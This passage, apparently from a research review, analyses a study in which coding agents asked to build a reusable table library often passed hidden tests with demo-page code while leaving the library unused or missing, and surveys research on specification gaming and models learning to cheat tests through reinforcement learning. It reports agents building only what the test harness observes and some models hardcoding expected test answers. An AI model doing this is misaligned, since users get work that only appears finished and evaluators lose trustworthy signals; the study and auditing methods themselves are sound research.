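The models are no longer current either. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first in Kryukov and Petrov's (2026) tests on tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, each solving 58 of 63 runs. *LeanReviewBench (2026)*, a benchmark for reviewing computer-checked mathematics, already cites OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A newer model might build a fully wired library every time, or it might leave more of it unconnected, and a better score on ordinary coding tasks wouldn't show which.

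No independent group appears to have published a replication. One would be feasible, because Ma and colleagues have released the code from every run, their audit tool, and the demo code for the no-access runs. Other researchers can check the verdicts without paying for new runs, and could also test whether the dead libraries work.

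## How the source audit and the disabling test work

Ma and colleagues based their verdicts on a search of the source code, and checked some of them by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. Searching is quick, but it can count a stray import as real use. Disabling code is more reliable, but it takes more work and is possible only when the library exists.

### The audit step by step

The audit treats each subsystem separately. The auditor first finds the library's code for that subsystem, say selection, and puts it in one of three classes:

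- Complete code has a method that stores and changes the relevant state, such as the set of selected rows.
- Presentational code only draws something or reports raw events, such as a drag of 12 pixels.
- If the library has no code for the subsystem, the class is "absent".

The auditor then finds the demo that the tests run on. The agents chose their own folder layouts, so it might be in `stories/`, in `src/stories/` or in a separate Storybook project. Finally, the auditor counts the runtime references, which are the imports and calls that the running demo uses to reach the library's code for that subsystem.

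The decision rule, in pseudocode, is:

```
function verdict(library, demo, subsystem):
    code = find_definition(library, subsystem)

    if code is missing:
        return ABSENT
    if code has no method that stores and changes the state:
        return ABSENT          # presentational code

    if count_runtime_references(demo, code) == 0:
        return DEAD
    return WIRED
```

In GPT's second guarded run, for example, the library has a complete sorting service, but the demo never imports it. The count is zero, so the verdict is "dead".

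Ma and colleagues define a subsystem as "wired" if the demo calls the library and doesn't also have its own copy of the behavior. The rule checks only for the call, and a single reference to the library is enough.

### Type-only imports and grid navigation

Both agents wrote their code in TypeScript, which adds type labels to JavaScript. A library can export a type, such as a description of what a sort order looks like, and a demo can import it to label a variable of its own:

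```ts
import { SortState } from "./library";

let current: SortState = { column: "File", direction: "ascending" };
```

The label only helps the compiler find mistakes. According to TypeScript's documentation, the compiler leaves the import out of the JavaScript it produces because the program uses it only for types. When the demo runs, this line doesn't connect it to any library code.

The audit therefore ignores type-only imports. In GPT's first guarded run, the demo imported types from the library but kept its own set of selected rows and its own function for changing that set. An audit that counted every import would have marked that selection code as wired.

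Grid navigation needs a different way of counting. To use a sorting service, a demo normally has to name the service's class, so a search for the class name finds it. A directive, the kind of Angular code that handles the arrow keys, becomes active when a developer writes its label on an element of the page:

```html
<table fuiTableArrowNavigationGroup>
```

The audit counts grid navigation as wired if the demo attaches a library directive or displays a library component that contains the navigation. A search for the directive's class name would have produced false "dead" verdicts for the first guarded runs of both GPT and Claude. In GPT's run, the demo imported the directive through a barrel, a file that re-exports code from other files. In Claude's run, the navigation was built into one of the library's components, so the demo got it by displaying that component.

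This rule is sensible, but it covers only the two ways these agents organized their code. Another agent might use a third way, and somebody would then have to extend the rule.

### Resizing in two deliveries

In the two agents' first open runs, both deliveries passed all 29 resize tests, and both libraries had code for storing column widths. This code was a service, `TableColumnSizingService`, in GPT's library and a class, `ColumnSizingState`, in Claude's.

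GPT's demo didn't import the service. It had its own method, shown here in shortened form:

```ts
// GPT's demo
resizeColumn(id, delta) {
  const old = this.sizing[id] ?? { width: 150, minWidth: 80 };
  const width = Math.max(old.minWidth, old.width + delta);
  this.sizing = { ...this.sizing, [id]: { ...old, width } };
}
```

With the default values, a column starts at 150 pixels and can't become narrower than 80. If the user drags its edge 100 pixels to the left, the new width is max(80, 150 − 100) = 80. The logic is correct, but it is in the demo, so another program can't import it.

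Claude's demo created an object from the library's class and passed each new width to it:

```ts
// Claude's demo
sizing = new ColumnSizingState(/* column settings */);

onResize(id, width) {
  this.sizing.setColumnWidth(id, width);
}
```

The source audit therefore calls resizing dead in GPT's delivery and wired in Claude's. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the body of the library's method with an early return in both deliveries. Claude's then looked roughly like this:

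```ts
// Claude's library after the edit
setColumnWidth(id, width) {
  return;    // previously: apply the width limits and store the result
}
```

They kept the method's name, arguments and types so the program would still compile. Otherwise a compiler error might make every test fail, and even a library the program never used would appear to be in use.

GPT's delivery still passed all 29 tests after the edit. Claude's passed 17, so 12 tests depended on the library's method. The other 17 probably include checks that don't need a width to change, such as whether the resize handle appears when the mouse is over a header. They could also include tests of behavior that the demo handles itself.

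### All fifteen ablations

Ma and colleagues repeated the test for every subsystem judged dead. They also disabled three wired subsystems as controls, to confirm that such an edit breaks tests when the demo uses the library.

| Subsystem | Verdict | Deliveries tested | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | dead | 5 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 in each |
| Sorting | dead | 4 | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 in each |
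| Resizing | dead | 3 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 in each |
| Resizing | wired | Claude, open run 1 | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Grid navigation | wired | Claude, guarded run 1 | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Grid navigation | wired | GPT, guarded run 2 | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

All fifteen results agree with the source audit. The drops are also too large to come from unreliable browser tests, which seem to change the result by about one test between reruns of the full suite.

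Claude's grid navigation is a useful control because it is the delivery in which the library's component contained the navigation. The researchers counted it as wired under the special counting rule, and 15 tests failed when they disabled the library's code.

The twelve "dead" verdicts are convincing because two different checks agree on them. An unchanged score isn't proof by itself, since the tests would also keep passing if someone disabled the wrong method. But in these twelve cases, the search had already found no reference from the demo to the library's code.

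None of the controls involved selection or sorting, which account for nine of the twelve dead results. This small gap in the design probably makes no difference, because it is hard to see how all 62 selection tests could pass on a page where selecting a row no longer worked.

The researchers checked the wired verdicts much less thoroughly. The twelve runs with access to the tests include 28 of these verdicts, and the researchers ran the disabling test on only three. The other 25, including all five for selection and all six for sorting, depend on the source search alone. Testing them shouldn't take much computing time, since the full suite took 52 seconds in one of Claude's runs, but somebody would have to find and edit the right method in each library.

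Researchers can't run an ablation on the eight cases with absent verdicts. They could instead disable the demo's own copy. If tests then failed, this would confirm that the tested behavior comes from the demo, but it wouldn't show that the library lacks such code. Checking that requires reading the library or trying to use it.

### What a deterministic audit guarantees

Ma and colleagues released the source audit as a Python script that needs no extra packages. The script is deterministic, so it always gives the same verdict for the same source. Because no person or language model judges the delivery, the verdict can't depend on who ran the audit or how persuasive the agent's final message was.

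The researchers also published the evidence for each verdict, including the location of the library's code and the number of references. A reader who doubts a verdict can check it in the files, which is much harder when a judge gives only an overall impression.

Yao and colleagues instead have a language model audit each submission, including its API design. This can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but repeating the audit may give a different result.

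A deterministic procedure can repeat the same mistake every time. The released script has an option that compares its verdicts with the published table and reports an error if any differ. All 48 verdicts match for the runs with access to the tests. This shows that anyone can reproduce the table from the source, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers wrote both the rule and the table, so a mistake in the rule would also appear in the table.

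The ablations are better evidence of accuracy because they run the program, but they cover only 15 of the 48 verdicts. A second team could classify the deliveries without seeing the published verdicts. Researchers could also disconnect some subsystems in a few working libraries and count how many the script finds.

The script also relies on some human decisions. Because the agents organized their projects differently, the researchers recorded exceptions to the usual folder layout by hand for individual runs. If someone entered the wrong folder for a demo, the script might find no references there and report a dead library. The researchers also wrote the script with help from coding agents and say they reviewed the result. The models they used included GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus family, which belong to the same two model families that the script evaluates. This is another reason to want an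 independent check, though it doesn't make the verdicts less reproducible.

The script counts any match with a library symbol as a reference, even if the matching code does nothing useful. Ma and colleagues point out that this favors the verdict "wired", so the audit should underreport detached libraries. Mistakes are therefore most likely among the 25 wired verdicts that nobody checked by ablation. The true number of detached subsystems is probably at least the 20 in the table.

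### Hard cases

The invented library `textkit`, which shortens a line of text, is useful for testing these methods. Suppose the demo calls the library but throws away the result:

```python
from textkit import shorten

shorten(text, width)                 # result ignored
print(shorten_line(text, width))     # the demo's own copy
```

The source audit finds a complete function and a reference to it, so it incorrectly reports "wired". An ablation reveals the mistake, because disabling `shorten` doesn't change the output. A table demo would have the same problem if it sent each selected row to the library's service but drew the checkboxes from its own list.

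A thin pass-through is harder to detect. Here the demo uses the result, but the library gets all the logic from the demo:

```python
# textkit.py
def shorten(text, width, method):
    return method(text, width)
```

Disabling this function breaks the tests, so the ablation wrongly suggests that the library does the shortening. The first step of the source audit can catch this if whoever classifies the code reads the function's body instead of relying on its name. Writing a fresh program would also expose the problem, because its author would have to supply the shortening code.

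The falling scores in the grid-navigation controls show that key presses go through the demo's directive. But scores would also fall if the directive merely forwarded the key presses to the demo, so Ma and colleagues go slightly too far when they say the controls confirm that the directive isn't a thin pass-through. Only reading the directive's code can establish where the logic is.

With partial duplication, the demo uses the library for some of a subsystem's behavior and its own copy for the rest. For example, it might send mouse drags to the library but calculate the width itself when the user resizes a column with the arrow keys. The source audit misses this because a single reference to the library is enough to count the subsystem as "wired". In an ablation, the mouse tests fail but the keyboard tests pass, so the researcher has to decide whether each passing test should depend on the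 disabled method. A bare count such as "17 of 29" isn't enough to decide this, but the names of the 17 tests might be.

Dynamic loading causes the opposite error, in which the source search reports a working library as unused. A program can read the library's name from a settings file and import it, so the name never appears in the demo's source. The disabling test reveals the error because the tests fail once the library is disabled.

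Calls that are not visible in the source are a common problem in program analysis. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) examined web applications built on frameworks, a category that includes Angular demos. The most common reason for missed calls was dynamic property access, where the program computes a property's name at runtime.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured how badly this can mislead an analyst. They used Joern, a code-analysis tool, to map which functions call which others in two Python programs, then ran the programs and recorded which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the map showed no route from the program's starting point to 123 functions, but at least 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 such functions ran.

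A few missing links caused much of this error. When asciinema starts, it stores each command's class, such as `RecordCommand`, as a value. It later creates the command from the value the user's input selects, so no line calls `RecordCommand` directly. Adding four missing links to the map connected 50 of the 113 functions.

These error rates don't carry over to other programs. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose the two programs because Joern's map and a hand-built one disagreed about them, and they say their counts don't describe Python programs in general. The table audit also works differently, since it searches for references instead of tracing complete routes. This cruder method does better on asciinema, where a search for the name `RecordCommand` would have found it in the main file.

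Running the program can prove a "not called" verdict wrong but can't prove it right. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) counts any call observed at runtime but missing from the static call graph as a definite miss. If a function doesn't run, the tests may not have reached the situation that needs it. Disabling the dead libraries has the same limit. It shows that the resize tests don't use GPT's service, but an untested feature could in principle use it.

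### Importing the library into a fresh program

Someone can check whether a library exists and works by importing it into a program the agent never saw, as in the `report.py` example.

Ma and colleagues wrote demo code, which they call "consumer kits", for the six no-access runs. Each kit is a Storybook project with about 28 stories, copied one for one from the official stories for the React table and using the same sample data. Most of the kits have an adapter, a layer of code that translates between the interface the stories were written for and the one the agent designed. One of Claude's libraries needed no adapter, and another needed one of 18 lines. The remaining four needed adapters of 152 to 382 lines.

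A kit can end up doing work that the library should do. The researchers compared every story with its React counterpart and published a list of the five things the kits do themselves. For example, the kits add the accessibility labels that mark a table as a grid, as the React stories do. In four of the six kits, the story adds the distance of a drag to the column's current width and passes the total to the library, which applies the minimum width and stores the result.

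Navigation behavior in one kit gave GPT's first no-access run undeserved credit. When the researchers removed it, the run's score fell from 170 to 148. The library would otherwise have ranked above GPT's second no-access run, but it now has the lowest score of all 18 runs. Ablation would probably have revealed the problem too, because the affected tests would have kept passing with the library's navigation code disabled.

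The released audit script doesn't cover the no-access runs. The researchers inspected the libraries and kits from those runs directly, and one of their verdicts doesn't follow their own rule. Claude's first no-access library has no directive for the arrow keys, so its grid navigation should count as absent, but the main results table lists it as wired. A note elsewhere in the paper discloses the missing directive.

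*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the fresh-program check into a benchmark. One agent designs a library from a description that leaves the interface open, and three other agents then use the library to write programs. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design and 242 programming problems. A library that can't be installed scores 0 on all its problems.

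The benchmark also shows that a newly written program needs checking even if it passes the tests. When the three agents had no library, their programs still passed 86.4% of the tests on average. With a library, the averages ranged from 84.1% to 86.6%, depending on who had designed it. The high figure without a library isn't surprising, because Orlanski and colleagues deliberately chose problems that an agent could solve without one. But it means the test results were almost useless for judging the libraries.

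They therefore combined correctness with a measure of how much code the library saved:

score = q² × ρ

Here q is the share of tests that a program passes, and ρ compares its size and complexity with those of an expert's solution. A program that matches the expert's has ρ = 1, and one twice as large on every measure has ρ = 0.5. The average score, multiplied by 100, was 34.4 without a library, 46.6 with an established library written by people, and 48.9 with the best agent-designed libraries, which came from Claude Opus 5.5.

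An evaluator who only wants to know whether a library works doesn't need this formula. They only need to keep the fresh program short, confirm that it calls the library, and disable the library's function to see whether the program's tests fail. An agent that writes the fresh program may not use the library unless someone insists. In one experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, a brief prompt asked GPT-5.6 Luna to use the library and write little code, but the model never opened the library in 24% of attempts.

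If the library works but the original demo doesn't use it, a fresh program built on the library will still run, so finding the duplicate copy takes the source audit or the disabling test on the original demo.

### Adapting the checks to other software

These methods work wherever a user asks for reusable code and the tests reach it through another program.

| What the user requests | What the tests run | What to disable | A suitable fresh program |
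|---|---|---|---|
| A command-line tool with a reusable core | The command | A function in the core | A script that imports the core and never runs the command |
| A web service with a separate pricing module | Requests to the service | The function that calculates a price | An invoice program that imports the module with no server running |
| A Python package with an example program | The example program | A function in the package | A script in a clean environment, outside the project folder |

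The table's resize method only had to store something, but many functions return a value, so an empty body can cause a misleading crash. Suppose a demo calls `shorten`, measures the length of the result, and then ignores both. If the disabled function returns nothing, measuring the length crashes the demo, and the library looks wired. Returning an empty string avoids this. Niedermayr and colleagues try two different values, which is safer still. For Java, *Descartes* (2018) describes a tool that makes these replacements automatically.

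For a command-line tool, the auditor should also count places where the program stores a function or class as a value. Many tools choose their commands this way, as asciinema does, so counting only direct calls would make some working code look unused.

A web service often keeps its state in a database, so the auditor has to determine which code changes that state. If the pricing module contains the code that updates the database, the module is complete, even though the data is stored elsewhere. If the code that receives web requests has its own copy of the update code, the pricing module may be unused. After disabling a function, the evaluator should restart the server and reset the database. Otherwise the old code may still be running, or prices saved during the first run may let the tests pass.

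Python's counterpart of a type-only import is an import under `if TYPE_CHECKING:`, which Python skips when the program runs. A more serious problem is that a computer can have two copies of the same package, one in the project folder and one installed earlier. If the evaluator edits one copy while the example program imports the other, the tests will still pass and the package will look unused. Printing `textkit.__file__` from the example program shows which copy it imports.

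Editing the function's source is also safer than replacing the function while the program is running. After `from textkit import shorten`, the example program has its own reference to the original function. Assigning a new function to `textkit.shorten` at that point doesn't change that reference, so the program would still call the original and the test would again report a working library as dead.

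## Why access to test results changes what agents build

Ma and colleagues argue that running the hidden tests during development led agents to work on the page the tests examined and neglect the library their users had asked for. The results fit this explanation. But the agents with access to the tests also had a gallery of example pages and a reason to build a demo, and the experiment can't fully separate these influences.

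### The evidence for an effect

All 18 runs used the same task description, so a difference in the request can't explain why only some runs delivered a library. In all seven runs with a detached subsystem, the agent had run the hidden tests. GPT's third guarded run was the only one in which the agent could run the hidden tests but never did, and its library had no detached subsystem.

Access to the tests also made the agents work longer. Without the tests, Claude finished in 17 to 27 minutes and 92 to 177 turns, where a turn is one response from the model. With them, it took 65 to 221 minutes and 212 to 968 turns, and it ran the tests 35 to 114 times.

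Some of the agents' working notes also support this account. In its third no-access run, GPT wrote that its package should offer "reusable pieces rather than a demo". In its third open run, which left selection, sorting and resizing out of the library, it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the program that runs the tests). But the researchers could read only summaries of the models' reasoning, and Claude wrote something similar in its second guarded run, where it looked for "the minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests and still delivered a fully wired library.

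Session length doesn't explain the pattern here, although long sessions can make a model lose track of its original instructions. GPT's second open run ended at message 82 with no library, while Claude's second guarded run, which was fully wired, was still going at message 541.

### A dead library requires a demo

Ma and colleagues report that no agent delivered a demo in the no-access runs. The researchers' own demo code called the library, so a library could hardly be judged dead. They would have found no dead libraries in those runs whether or not test results affect how an agent builds.

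GPT's third guarded run has the same problem. The agent neither ran the tests nor built a demo, so the run can't show which of the two mattered.

The comparison is fairer for absent verdicts, because an agent can leave the sorting code out of a library whether or not it also writes a page. Three of the twelve access runs had at least one absent subsystem. The published table lists none for the six runs without access, although it should arguably count Claude's missing arrow-key directive. Even three against none is weak evidence, because three such runs placed at random among the 18 would all fall in the access group about 27% of the time. The severity of the cases is more persuasive, since GPT's second open run had no library at all and no run without access came close to that.

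The claim about demos may also have an exception. In the final message of its second no-access run, Claude mentioned a demo application that "exercises both native and div modes with sort + selection". Ma and colleagues may have meant only that no such run delivered a demo the hidden tests could run on. The released code for that run would show whether the application exists and whether it uses the library for sorting and selection. If so, this would be a single example of an agent building a demo without test results and connecting it properly to the library.

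Besides test results, agents in the access conditions received the Storybook for the React table, and their test command worked only if they had their own Storybook running at a set local address. To get results, an agent therefore had to build a page for each story the tests would open. An agent that ports pages one at a time might easily write each page's behavior into the page itself, even if it never sees a test result. The no-access agents could have found the original stories in the React source, but their instructions didn't list them as a resource.

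### Which conclusions survive

The effect of using the tests on scores is hard to dispute. All eleven runs in which the agent used them scored 221 or 222, and none of the other seven scored above 189. The example pages may have contributed to the increase, but an agent can obviously fix failing behaviors more easily when it can see which ones fail.

Having to build a demo doesn't force an agent to bypass its library. In four of its runs, Claude built a demo and connected all four subsystems to it. GPT regularly connected its grid navigation but left the other three subsystems unused.

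The experiment doesn't establish that the test results caused the detachment, because the demo and the example pages arrived with them. Two additional conditions would help to separate these causes:

| Condition | Agent must build a demo | Example pages supplied | Test results available |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access (already run) | No | No | No |
| Demo only (proposed) | Yes | No | No |
| Demo and examples (proposed) | Yes | Yes | No |
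| Guarded or open access (already run) | Yes, to use the tests | Yes | Yes |

If dead libraries were as common in the demo-only condition as they were with access, the need for a demo would be enough to explain them. Six demo-only runs could test this. Among access runs where the agent wrote its own demo, 64% had detached libraries. At that rate, the chance that all six demo-only runs would be fully wired is 0.36⁶, or about 0.2%. Detecting a smaller effect of the demo would take many more runs.

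Ma and colleagues also propose varying the feedback. An agent could receive only the number of passing tests, a limited number of test runs, or a single verdict at the end. If detachment declined as the feedback became more limited, that would be good evidence that the results themselves matter.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Models added features to software that had been built up by either agents or people. The researchers ran the experiment twice, changing only whether the project included the tests for previously accepted features. The number of retries, the model settings and the surrounding software stayed the same. However, one model's first run had a proxy server fault, and another model's two runs used different server arrangements, so the researchers did not attribute the change in either model's raw results to visible tests. They relied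 instead on the gap between the agent-built and human-built software, because any such disturbance would affect both.

### Did the warning help?

Only the guarded instructions warned that the tests weren't the goal. All three of Claude's guarded runs were fully wired, compared with one of its three open runs. But selection, sorting and resizing were all dead in the two guarded runs where GPT used the tests, so the warning didn't prevent detachment there.

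The Claude result could easily be luck. If two of its six runs were going to have a detached subsystem regardless of the wording, both would fall in the open group one time in five. GPT's results may also differ between the groups. Its guarded libraries at least contained code for every subsystem, while two of its three open runs were missing some.

Besides omitting the warning and changing the stopping condition, the open instructions added the tests to the stated goal and recommended reading the React stories as well as the source code.

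The open instructions also dropped a piece of advice about structure, a less obvious change that may matter just as much. The guarded instructions recommended "signals or services for state, directives for behaviors" (a signal is Angular's way of storing a value that can change), and the detached deliveries either lacked reusable services or didn't use them. The task description still asked for services in both conditions, so dropping the advice may have had little effect, but nobody can tell from these runs.

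Some evidence from other tasks makes a modest effect plausible. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight kinds of task in which they could easily score well by doing something nobody wanted, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. Explicitly telling models not to use the exploit reduced how often they used it, except for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales task, but much less in the programming tasks built around a faulty test.

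Those instructions named the exact behavior to avoid. The guarded warning was much vaguer, since an agent could agree that the tests weren't the goal and still not realize that its demo had to use the library. A more comparable instruction would be "the demo must import its sorting, selection and resizing from the library". Researchers could add that sentence to the open instructions, change nothing else, and see whether agents still produce dead libraries.

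### Why grid navigation stayed wired

Agents wired up grid navigation in eleven of the twelve runs with access to test results, and the twelfth had no library. Ma and colleagues conjecture that the form of the original code explains this. In the React table, sorting and selection are functions that store and update some information, and a page can replace them with a variable and a few lines of its own code. But arrow-key navigation has to attach to elements on the page and move the keyboard focus between them, and the task description asked for a directive to do this.

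A directive is also easy to connect, since the developer only has to import it and add its label to the table element. A sorting service takes more work, because the page must obtain it, send it each click and display the rows it returns. Writing a private copy therefore saves some work for sorting, but almost none for grid navigation.

Resizing complicates the conjecture because the task description asked for both a directive and a service for column sizing, yet resizing was detached in six runs. The result still fits the conjecture if what matters is where the code stores its information, since a page can store column widths as easily as selected rows. But the four subsystems also differ in difficulty, size and the number of tests that cover them. A better test would ask for the same feature in two forms, such as sorting as a service in some runs and as a directive in others.

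### Repeated feedback and overfitting

Statisticians have studied in detail what goes wrong when someone uses the same test repeatedly. Suppose a competition has 222 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A competitor who knows nothing guesses at random and gets about half right. The competitor then changes one answer at a time, resubmits, and keeps each change that raises the score. After trying 222 changes, the competitor has a perfect score but would still get only about half of any new questions right.

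This is overfitting through adaptive reuse. Each submission depends on earlier results, so the hidden answers gradually influence the submissions even though nobody reveals them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams can submit many times to a public leaderboard. Organizers often round the scores or limit how frequently teams can submit. Blum and Hardt describe these measures as poorly understood rules of thumb.

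Their algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, presents it in terms of error rates. Let R be the best error rate reported so far, starting at 1, and let η be a chosen threshold. For each new submission f with measured error E(f):

- if E(f) < R − η, the leaderboard reports E(f), which becomes the new R;
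- otherwise it reports the old R again.

In the example, changing one answer changes the error rate by 1/222, or about 0.0045. With η = 0.01, the competitor would see no difference after a single change and couldn't tell which guesses were right.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents another method, Thresholdout, for an analyst who has a training set and wants to check many findings against a separate holdout set. The algorithm compares each result on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have calculated without it. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

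The test command in the Microsoft study had no such protection and reported the result of each of the 222 tests by name. Each run could therefore provide up to 222 bits, compared with at most log₂ 223, or about 7.8 bits, from a total alone. The agent that ran the suite 114 times could in principle have received over 25,000 bits, though most results would have repeated earlier ones.

A test set becomes development data when its results guide further work, even if its contents stay hidden, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes in a discussion of agents for physical tasks. That doesn't always make the results misleading. The same paper describes a benchmark in which agents could query a development evaluation while they devised training methods for robots. When the agents could rehearse the evaluation tasks, their final development scores predicted the official scores to within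 5 points.

#### Why this account is incomplete

Overfitting would mean that the demo handles the tested cases much better than other cases of the same kind. For a demo d, the gap is

overfitting = S(d) − P(d)

where S(d) is the share of the 222 tests that it passes, and P(d) is the share it would pass if somebody could test every relevant behavior of the page.

Both terms depend only on the demo, so the library could still be missing even if P(d) were 100% and the gap were zero. The competitor's answers are worthless on new questions, but the table demos do sort rows, track selections and resize columns. Some of them may fail on untested cases, and fresh tests of the page could measure that. The Ladder or Thresholdout would make the score a better estimate of how the page behaves, but the user most needed to know whether the agent had built the library.

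Repeated feedback may still have contributed by directing the agent's effort. Suppose the test "sort arrow moves to clicked column" fails. The agent can correct the library's sorting service and connect the page to it, or it can write a few lines in the story. Both make the test pass, but the few lines are quicker to write. Once the test passes, no later result gives the agent a reason to move the code into the library. Over dozens of rounds, the page steadily improves while mistakes in an unused service stay hidden.

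This could explain why an agent would leave a half-finished service in place and build a working copy beside it, but the order of events is still a guess. The researchers released the session logs, so readers could check whether the agents wrote the services before the demo's copies and whether they made the copies because tests were failing.

### Does training teach the habit?

Developers train many coding models with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behavior more likely. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on whether the code passes tests. Ma and colleagues raise the possibility that models trained this way learn to treat passing tests as the whole job, but say they can't tell from their experiment whether this is so.

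If a faulty test suite accepts a change that doesn't solve the problem, training rewards the wrong behavior, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Developers can also believe they have fixed such tests when they haven't. In the study, a language model judged whether new tests would block known bad solutions. When the researchers ran the tests, 30 of the 61 approvals they could check were wrong.

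Experiments that compare a model before and after training give the best evidence that such rewards can teach a habit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models on number puzzles in which they could override the program that checked their answers, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. It cheated by writing the visible tests' expected answers into its code, a different method from the one it had practiced. The models learned to imitate example solutions before the RL stage, so RL wasn't the only influence, but it raised the cheating rate further in all three models tested.

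Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar rise in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. After they trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on problems it could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. But ordinary RL on programming tasks didn't by itself teach the model to cheat, apart from one small rise. So the quality of the training tasks seems to matter a lot, and it would be wrong to blame test-based rewards in general.

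Comparisons between released models are less conclusive. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models in which developers had trained one model from the other with RL. Exploitation rates were 32–170% higher after RL across the four pairs, and the increase was larger on programming tasks. But some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates of 0.4–0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 12–16% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. Their later training differed in more than the use of RL, so the paper claims only an association.

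Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, takes the position that frontier models learn to look for leaked answers in training environments that leak them.

These findings don't directly explain the table libraries. The agents in these experiments cheated by tampering with a checker or writing code that is wrong outside the tests, whereas GPT's demos contained working code in the wrong place. The companies haven't published enough about the training of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for outsiders to say whether it rewarded anything similar. Even if test-based rewards do encourage the habit, they don't make it inevitable, since Claude produced four fully wired libraries.

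A variant of the hypothesis seems more relevant, though it is also conjecture. Training might encourage agents to skip the library even if every test is correct. Suppose an agent earns the same reward for a working page with or without a library behind it. Building the library then adds work but no reward, so training may gradually favor skipping it. Researchers could investigate this by giving the table task to an open model before and after RL, with the same agent software, provided the pre-RL model can complete enough of the task for a comparison.

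### Is it reward hacking?

Ma and colleagues argue that a correct table passes their tests, that the agents couldn't read the test code, and that the instructions never made a high score the goal. On this view, the agents passed sound tests that put no constraint on the library, rather than exploiting defective ones.

Broader definitions arguably cover these cases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation. GPT's second open run meets both conditions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes cases where the scoring rules are reasonable but an omission in the environment lets an agent bypass the challenge. Nothing required the demo to use the library, which looks like such an omission.

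Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming leaves more room for argument, because it depends on what counts as the specification. If the tests are the specification, the 1,758-line file qualifies. If the task description is the specification, the agent simply failed to follow instructions, because the literal text ruled out monolithic demos.

Some researchers also use "reward hacking" only for exploitation during training, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note. By that definition, the term can't apply to the agents in the Microsoft study, regardless of what they delivered, because they received no reward and learned nothing that would carry over to another run.

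*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, describes reward hacking as optimizing a proxy while degrading the true objective. It uses the tests available to the agent as the proxy and held-out tests as the true objective. The description fits GPT's second open run well, since a user who wanted a library got none. But held-out tests might not detect this, because they would also pass if they ran through the same demo. It is less clear whether the description fits a run with a dead library, because if the unused code works, the user may be better off than with the unfinished library from a no-access run.

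Ma and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about whether the agents gamed a proxy. They distinguish their finding from proxy gaming, but later consider whether the agents acted from poor integrity or poor competence. They describe the integrity reading as "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy" and say the agents' notes favor it. Whether a run counts as gaming can depend on whether the definition is based on the quality of the tests or on what the agent knew.

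The label affects how people try to fix the problem. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) observes that the usual remedy for specification gaming is to refine the objective. Here, an evaluator who looked only for tests that accept wrong behavior on the page might find nothing to fix. The objective also needs a requirement about the library, and the evaluator needs a way to check it.

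Two teams could also report very different rates of reward hacking from identical runs if they define it differently. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* defines an exploit as a change that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. A team that applied this definition by comparing only the pages could count a flawless demo with no library as a success and keep it as a good training example. Under the definition used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the same delivery would count as gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the reward. For a requested library, that would mean reporting whether the library exists and works, in addition to the test score. The two teams could do this without agreeing on what to call the behavior.

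## Whether agents check and report their own work

The agents in the Microsoft study could have found some of these problems themselves. In GPT's second open run, trying to import the library once would have shown that it didn't exist.

### Validation self-awareness

Ma and colleagues found that all 18 runs lacked what they call "validation self-awareness", the disposition to choose a check that fits the artifact and to start that check unprompted. A check fits if it uses the artifact the way its users will. By this standard, a competent engineer checks a web interface by opening it in a browser, a web service by sending it requests, and a command-line tool by running it.

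The best evidence comes from the six no-access runs, in which the agents had to devise their own checks. They wrote 1 to 11 unit test files per run and never ran Playwright. Their tests didn't cover what happens when a user drags a column edge or presses an arrow key.

In one of the six runs, Claude's third, the agent started a server and saw that the page's HTML appeared. It then considered a fuller test with "a headless browser" (one that a program can operate without a visible window), but skipped it because "the unit tests cover the logic". A browser test would probably have caught some of the 33 behaviors that its library got wrong.

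There is less evidence about whether the agents would check their work unprompted. The no-access instructions told them to "build and test" their components, so the agents chose only which tests to write. In the other twelve runs, the researchers supplied a browser test suite. Agents that used it had little reason to write another, so these runs can't show what they would have done without it.

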